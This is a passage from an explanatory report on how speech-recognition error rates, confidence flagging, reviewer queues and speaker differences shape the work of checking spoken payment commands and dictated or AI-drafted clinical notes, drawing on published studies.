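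The second reviewer needs the recording too, or the operator will count misheard payments as correct approvals. Asking the customer afterward can also reveal a payment that matched their words but not what they wanted.

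## How transcription error rates set the review workload

A reviewer who checks transcripts for mistakes has to listen to every recording, including those the recogniser transcribed perfectly. A more accurate recogniser therefore reduces the number of corrections but shortens the listening time only slightly, unless the operator also sends fewer commands for review.

### Checking time and correction time

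Review time has two parts:

review time = (items checked × time to check one) + (errors caught × extra time to correct one)

Suppose a clerk takes 15 seconds to check a payment against its recording and another 20 to correct a wrong one. A hundred payments with ten errors take 25 minutes to check and about three to correct. If the recogniser made half as many errors, the clerk would save less than two minutes.

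Valor Miró, Silvestre-Cerdà and colleagues (2015), in *Efficiency and usability study of innovative computer-aided transcription strategies*, measured how long lecturers in Valencia took to check and correct automatic transcripts of their own videos. In the first stage, 20 lecturers each checked a whole video. They spent about 1.4 seconds on each correct word, mostly listening to it, and 4.4 seconds on each wrong one, so a correction added about three seconds. Deleting an unwanted word took little longer than confirming a correct one, while replacing a word or adding a missing one took about five seconds in total.

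At those speeds, checking 1,000 ten-word commands would take 3 hours 48 minutes even if every word were right. Corrections would add 25 minutes at a word error rate of 5% and five minutes at 1%, so removing four-fifths of the errors would save only 8% of the total time. This is a rough estimate, because the lecturers' transcripts were of lectures rather than commands, and most had error rates of 20–25%.

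Fong, Borsky and colleagues (2018), in *Manual Post-editing of Automatically Transcribed Speeches from the Icelandic Parliament*, found a similar minimum. Parliamentary editors prepared 239 machine-transcribed speeches for publication, and the researchers fitted a straight line to the editing times:

seconds per word = 1.08 + 0.019 × edit distance

Edit distance is the percentage of words that differ between the machine's transcript and the published text, calculated the same way as word error rate. Editors would still need 1.08 seconds per word at an edit distance of zero. The machine transcripts had an average edit distance of 24%, and editors took 1.52 seconds per word on them. Editors took 1.32 seconds per word on transcripts that people had typed, and would work equally fast on machine transcripts with an edit distance of 12.6%.

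The line poorly predicts the time per word for any single speech, since edit distance explained only about a tenth of the variation. The editors also improved grammar and added context, so they spent part of the 1.08 seconds on work that a payment reviewer would not do.

A reviewer can save time by rejecting a command instead of correcting it. In *Correct Me If You Can* (2020), a study of machine translation, correcting a sentence took about five times as long as marking its errors. A clerk who hears "fifteen" but sees £50 could reject the payment. That would shift some of the work to the customer, who would have to give the command again.

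### When a machine transcript saves work

If a transcript contains enough errors, typing the words from scratch is quicker than correcting it. In *The effects of automatic speech recognition quality on human transcription latency* (2016), Gaur and colleagues gave machine transcripts of varying accuracy to people on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small tasks. There were 160 participants, according to a 2015 abstract with the same title. Starting from a machine transcript saved time only when its word error rate was under 30%. The researchers also warn that transcribers may not realise when a transcript is too inaccurate to be worth correcting.

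Below that threshold, correcting a transcript instead of writing one from scratch can save a lot of time. The lecturers in Valor Miró's study took 5.4 minutes to correct the transcript for each minute of video, whereas people in an earlier study of the same video collection took 10.1 minutes per minute of video to transcribe from scratch.

Most current recognisers have word error rates well under 30%, but the two strong ones tested on Nepali-accented English were at about 38%. A reviewer might handle those speakers' commands faster by ignoring the transcript and typing what they hear. The 30% threshold also only indicates whether a transcript saves the reviewer time. At a word error rate of 29% it would, even though about 97% of ten-word commands would contain at least one error if errors were independent.

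The speaker can also choose not to dictate. *Assessing the Reliability, Accuracy, and Relevance of Artificial Intelligence Speech Recognition* (Atiku, Owolanke and Olakotan, 2026) reviews 32 studies of speech recognition in healthcare. In controlled experiments, speech recognition slowed documentation by 16–18% compared with typing and produced more errors. Other studies in the review report time savings, especially with newer tools that draft the whole note, though people still had to check the drafts.

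### Checking only flagged commands

The operator can reduce listening by having software flag doubtful commands and sending only those to a reviewer. The reduction is smaller when the software mistakenly flags more commands that were transcribed correctly.

Let c again be the coverage, here the share of wrong commands flagged, and b the share of correct commands flagged by mistake (the false-flag rate). With a command error rate of e, the share of all commands flagged is

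b + e(c − b)

and flag precision, the share of flagged commands that are in fact wrong, is

ec / (ec + (1 − e)b)

The table shows a hypothetical example with 1,000 ten-word commands. It assumes that word errors are independent, that any word error makes a command wrong, and that the software flags 90% of wrong commands and 10% of correct ones at every error rate. The review times use the lecturers' speeds and assume that the reviewer corrects every error in the commands they check.

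| w | Wrong commands | Wrong and flagged | Correct but flagged | Total flagged | Flag precision | Time to review flagged commands | Time to review all commands |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 401 | 361 | 60 | 421 | 86% | 1 h 59 min | 4 h 13 min |
| 1% | 96 | 86 | 90 | 176 | 49% | 45 min | 3 h 53 min |
| 0.1% | 10 | 9 | 99 | 108 | 8% | 25 min | 3 h 49 min |

Between the first row and the last, the number of wrong commands falls by 98%, but the number of flags falls by only 74%. Even with a perfect recogniser, the software would raise 100 flags, which would take 23 minutes to listen to, because it flags 10% of correct commands. Once errors are rare, the operator can cut the review time much further only by reducing false flags. For at least half the flags to mark wrong commands at a word error rate of 0.1%, the software could flag no more than about 0.9% of correct commands.

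Flags with low precision can still be worth reviewing if a wrong action would do enough harm. When 8% of flagged commands are wrong and the harm from a wrong action is set at 10, the cost rule puts the expected loss from skipping a check at about 0.9, three times the 0.3 effort of a check in the earlier examples. If the harm is only 1, the expected loss is 0.17 and the operator should let the command through. A bank could therefore keep reviewing flagged payments but stop reviewing flagged requests for music.

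That calculation assumes the reviewer notices every error. If the reviewer caught fewer than about a third, even the flagged payments would not be worth checking at these costs. People miss more errors when errors are rare, so a reviewer who finds nine among 108 flags may well overlook some that they would have caught among the 421.

### How well real flags work

*Evaluating ASR Confidence Scores for Automated Error Detection in User-Assisted Correction Interfaces* (Kuhn, Kersken and Zimmermann, 2025) tested the confidence scores of nine speech recognisers on 90 English recordings. Depending on the recogniser, flagging every word that scored below a cut-off caught 36–64% of the wrong words, and 41–55% of the flagged words were wrong. The researchers chose the best cut-off for each recording using the correct transcript, which a live system would not have, so performance in use would probably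 be worse.

The most accurate recogniser, Speechmatics, had a word error rate of 5%. It flagged half of its errors, and half of the words it flagged were errors. Those averages imply that it also flagged about 3% of correct words. If false flags occur independently, roughly a quarter of correctly transcribed ten-word commands would contain at least one, compared with a tenth in the illustration. An operator who reviewed every command with a flagged word would therefore have a much higher minimum workload.

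A word that the recogniser drops has no confidence score, so flags based on confidence can't point to a missing "don't". Kuhn and colleagues had to leave 7,489 dropped words out of their test for this reason. Short replies can also disappear. Atiku and colleagues describe tests in which Google's and Amazon's recognisers got over 90% of sounds such as "mm-hm" and "uh-uh" wrong, typically by omitting or distorting them. If a customer refuses a payment by saying "uh-uh", the transcript may contain no reply for a reviewer to check.

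Kuhn and colleagues also asked 36 people to correct German transcripts while the audio played, with no chance to replay it. Participants removed 47% of the errors when nothing was highlighted, 48% when the software highlighted about 4% of words, and 45% when it highlighted 13–21%. The differences were not statistically significant. With the lighter highlighting, participants' odds of changing an error were 2.6 times higher if it was highlighted. Highlighting seems to have changed which errors people corrected but not how many.

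In the second stage of their study, Valor Miró and colleagues let lecturers check only the words flagged as lowest in confidence, usually 10–20% of the transcript. Review time fell from 5.2 times the length of the video to 2.2 times. However, the flags covered only about half of the wrong words, and the finished transcripts still had a word error rate of 8%. Selective review did not remove significantly more errors per minute than full review. Nearly half of the 23 lecturers switched back to full review because they wanted a perfect transcript.

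A remaining error rate of 8% may be acceptable for lecture subtitles, but payments would still need the speaker's confirmation.

An operator with a fixed number of reviewer hours can also choose what to check by weighing the errors expected in each segment of a recording against the time needed to review it. *Transcribing Against Time* (Sperber, Neubig and colleagues, 2017) describes software that estimates both and updates its time estimates as the transcriber works. In a user study, it raised efficiency by 15% on average, and by 42% for the people whose speeds differed most from the initial estimate. A bank would need to rank commands by expected harm rather than number of errors, since one wrong digit in a house deposit matters more than five wrong words in a request for the weather.

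### When reviews arrive faster than people can do them

Third-party review also needs enough reviewers at the right time. Divide the commands arriving for review each hour by the number a reviewer can handle in an hour, and call the result u. In the simplest standard model of a queue, with one reviewer, random arrivals and review times that vary randomly, the average wait before a review starts is

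average review time × u / (1 − u)

For a reviewer who takes one minute per command and can therefore handle 60 an hour, the waits are:

| Arrivals per hour | u | Average wait |
|---|---|---|
| 30 | 50% | 1 minute |
| 48 | 80% | 4 minutes |
| 54 | 90% | 9 minutes |
| 57 | 95% | 19 minutes |

Going from 54 to 57 arrivals an hour adds only three reviews an hour but more than doubles the wait. The reviewer can't save idle time from quiet periods for busy ones, when a queue forms. At 57 arrivals an hour, which is 95% of capacity, the reviewer can do only three extra reviews an hour to clear that queue. At 60 or more, the queue has no stable length and tends to keep growing.

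Noise makes this worse because it affects many commands at once. Suppose a delivery firm's drivers give 270 spoken commands an hour and the firm uses the flagging software from the illustration. At a word error rate of 1%, the reviewer receives about 48 commands an hour. If a storm raises the error rate to 5% for one hour, about 114 arrive. The reviewer can handle only 60 in that hour, which leaves 54. After the storm, the reviewer has time for 12 extra reviews an hour, so clearing the backlog takes another four and a half hours.

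The word error rate in this example averages only 1.4% over a ten-hour day. A steady rate of 1.4% would produce about 55 flags an hour, so a manager who planned from the daily average would conclude that one reviewer would be enough.

Backlogs occur even without storms. Members of the Icelandic parliament gave 279 speeches during Fong and colleagues' three-day experiment, and the editors had not processed 35 of them by the end. *Analysis of Errors in Dictated Clinical Documents Assisted by Speech Recognition Software* (Zhou, Blackley and colleagues, 2018) reports that US physicians took a median of 23 hours to review and sign their dictated notes after a transcriptionist had returned them, but the mean was over four and a half days, and one note waited 146 days. Other staff could read the notes before the physician signed them, so the signature requirement did not block access to unreviewed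 notes.

A long review queue does no direct harm beyond the delay if the operator holds each command until someone has reviewed it, but if the software releases commands after a time limit, some will run without review when there are too few reviewers. For payments, letting old commands expire is safer than releasing them, since the customer can ask again. Third-party review is poorly suited to instructions that must take effect within seconds.

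Adding people does not always solve the problem when they have to keep up with live speech. *Communication Access Real-Time Translation Through Collaborative Correction of Automatic Speech Recognition* (2025) reports an experiment in which 20 groups of three people corrected captions during a ten-minute video. On average, the groups removed only a third of the errors, cutting the word error rate from 9.3% to 6.2%. Dividing the work differently made no significant difference. Of the 60 participants, 33 wrote that they could not follow the content at all while editing, which suggests that people correcting words at this speed would struggle to judge whether a command made sense.

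Self-confirmation has no such queue. If a thousand customers each spend three seconds checking a payment, they do 50 minutes of checking in total, but none of them waits for another. The operator doesn't have to pay reviewers because customers use their own time to check.

### Speakers who face more checks

People whom the recogniser mishears more often get more questions, so they account for more of that time. The next table shows results for the flagging software from the illustration when four speakers each give 1,000 ten-word commands.

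| Speaker's w | Commands flagged | Wrong commands not flagged |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 176 | 10 |
| 3% | 310 | 26 |
| 10% | 621 | 65 |
| 30% | 877 | 97 |

The speaker with a 30% error rate faces nearly three times as many checks as the speaker with a 3% error rate, yet has nearly four times as many wrong commands go through unflagged. The true gap may be wider, because the table uses the same flagging accuracy for everyone. Kuhn and colleagues cite research suggesting that confidence scores become less reliable as recognition gets worse.

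Capping the number of questions per customer would even out the checking, but it would let through more wrong payments from the people whose speech the recogniser transcribes least accurately. A bank could instead offer those customers a quicker way to check, such as tapping one of two amounts, or let them type the amount.

Studies of clinical speech recognition suggest which speakers may have higher error rates, though not every study finds differences between groups. Atiku and colleagues report higher error rates for Black speakers in one evaluation of commercial systems, and more reports with errors from radiologists who spoke English as a second language. In one study of psychotherapy sessions, error rates were nearly identical for men and women and for patients and therapists. Zhou and colleagues also found no significant difference between male and female physicians, but surgeons had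 6.0 errors per 100 words, compared with 8.1 for other physicians.

For *Ambient AI in primary care* (2026), Blease, Kharko and colleagues asked British general practitioners which consultations led to more errors in notes drafted by AI scribes. Of the 141 who used such tools, 38% named consultations with several people in the room, 31% patients whose first language was not English, 21% patients with a speech impairment, and 20% noisy surroundings. These figures reflect doctors' impressions, not error rates, but Blease and colleagues conclude that doctors should check notes from such consultations more carefully or sometimes not use the tool.

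Corrections can reduce a speaker's later review work if the recogniser learns from them. In the third stage of Valor Miró and colleagues' study, lecturers corrected some low-confidence words, and the software then adapted to each lecturer's voice and vocabulary and transcribed the video again. The corrections alone lowered the word error rate from 28.4% to 25.0%, and the adaptation lowered it further to 18.7%. The adaptation needed up to about 25 minutes of corrected speech per lecturer. With only the four minutes or so from that stage, the rate would have been 24.0%.

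A payment app could learn in a similar way from the amounts its customers confirm. But if a customer said "fifteen" and mistakenly confirmed "fifty", the app would learn to repeat that error, so it should learn only from amounts the customer has typed or corrected.

### What reviewers catch in dictated notes

Medical dictation gives the best measurements of what review achieves, because hospitals have long had two people check each text. Zhou and colleagues studied 217 notes that 144 physicians at two US health systems dictated in 2016. Speech recognition software produced the first version of each note, a professional transcriptionist edited it, and the physician reviewed and signed it. The researchers compared each version with their own careful transcript of the recording.

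An error counted as clinically significant if it could plausibly change how someone read the note and so affect the patient's care, including indirectly through billing or a lawsuit.

| Version | All errors | Errors per 100 words | Clinically significant errors | Notes with a clinically significant error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recogniser | 8,161 | 7.4 | 468 | 63.6% |
| After the transcriptionist | 461 | 0.4 | 41 | 14.7% |
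| After the physician | 328 | 0.3 | 21 | 7.8% |

The transcriptionists reduced the number of errors by 94%, and the physicians reduced the remaining errors by another 29%. For clinically significant errors, the reductions were 91% and 49%. These are net figures, since either person could also have introduced new mistakes.

The transcriptionists, who were third-party reviewers, and the physicians, who were the speakers, had very different tasks, so comparing their results doesn't establish that reviewers outperform speakers. Transcriptionists edit for a living and worked on drafts with about one error per 14 words. Physicians received texts with about one error per 240 words, often read them a day or more after dictating, and had to find errors that a professional had already missed. Zhou and colleagues suspect that some physicians barely read their notes. Sixteen signed notes still contained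 the marks that transcriptionists leave in place of unintelligible words, and in three of those notes the missing word was clinically significant.

Some errors survived both reviews. A physician prescribed oxycodone, an opioid painkiller, every four hours as needed, but the signed note left out "as needed" and still read like a normal prescription. In another note, "groin mass" was still transcribed as "grown mass". The recogniser also turned a 17-year-old patient into a 70-year-old, the same kind of error as confusing "fifteen" with "fifty".

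The signed notes probably contained somewhat more errors than the 328 the researchers found. When two annotators independently marked errors in 33 of the versions, each missed about 22% of the errors the other had found, though most of the errors that only one of them found were minor.

Zhou and colleagues compared the text with the audio, so these figures measure transcription error. Other figures in the field are easy to mistake for word error rates. Atiku and colleagues list 71% for emergency department notes alongside word error rates, but they explain in their introduction that it is the share of notes with at least one error. In Zhou and colleagues' study, 96% of first drafts had at least one error, although the word error rate was 7.4%.

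### What reviewers catch in AI-drafted notes

An AI scribe adds a second source of error because it also summarises the consultation after transcribing it. The speech recogniser may transcribe a drug's name incorrectly. Even with a perfect transcript, the language model may omit a symptom, attribute the spouse's medication to the patient, or add advice that nobody gave. Word error rate measures only the transcription errors, not these errors in the summary.

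In *Quality of Clinical Notes Created by Ambient Listening Generative AI* (Taylor, Jost and colleagues, 2026), physicians at a Californian health system rated AI drafts of their own notes during a trial in July and August 2024. Of 356 drafts, 18% omitted something the physician would have included, 11.5% contained invented information, and 9.3% wrongly included or misattributed something said during the visit. Physicians judged that 19 drafts (5.3%) had an error that could cause serious harm if uncorrected. One draft included an instruction for a patient with ankle pain to start taking aspirin, which was not the plan.

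The physicians checked the drafts mainly from memory, usually on the same day, and nobody compared the drafts with recordings. The percentages therefore cover only the errors that physicians noticed. They also combine transcription errors with summarization errors. If a draft reported an electrocardiogram as an echocardiogram, the cause might be a misheard word or a wrong summary, and a reader of the note could not tell which.

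Physicians changed nothing in 14.9% of the 960 notes for which the scribe's supplier had editing data. They may still have read those notes carefully, because physicians had no concerns about 68% of the drafts they rated. They even edited many notes that contained no error of the kinds in the survey, perhaps to improve the style. An editing rate, like an approval rate, doesn't show who read the draft carefully.

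In Blease and colleagues' August 2025 survey, 32% of the doctors who used scribes said they saw errors often or always, and 14% rated the errors' implications as significant to critical. These answers measure errors less directly than Taylor and colleagues' ratings, because the doctors were recalling their general experience rather than judging particular notes. Doctors who seldom check the notes will also report fewer errors. In the same survey, 80% thought the tools reduced their documentation time.

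Fuster-Casanovas, Vidal-Alaball and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Patient and Professional Satisfaction and Documentation Time Reduction*, timed the reviews in Catalan primary care. Doctors and nurses spent time equal to an average of 15.2% of the consultation checking the draft, or about a minute and a half for a ten-minute visit, even though 26% of the drafts needed no edits. The researchers excluded reviews that took less than ten seconds or less than 2% of the consultation, so the average omits notes that were approved almost at once. They had no usable times for notes written by hand, so they could not show whether the scribe saved time overall.

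Fifteen per cent is far below the 2.56 times the length of a speech that Fong and colleagues' editors would have needed with a perfect transcript. The clinicians read a short summary and compared it with their memory, while the editors listened to recordings and prepared a full text for publication. Relying on memory makes checking quick enough for a busy clinic, but a doctor who has forgotten that the patient mentioned weight loss will not notice that the note omits it.
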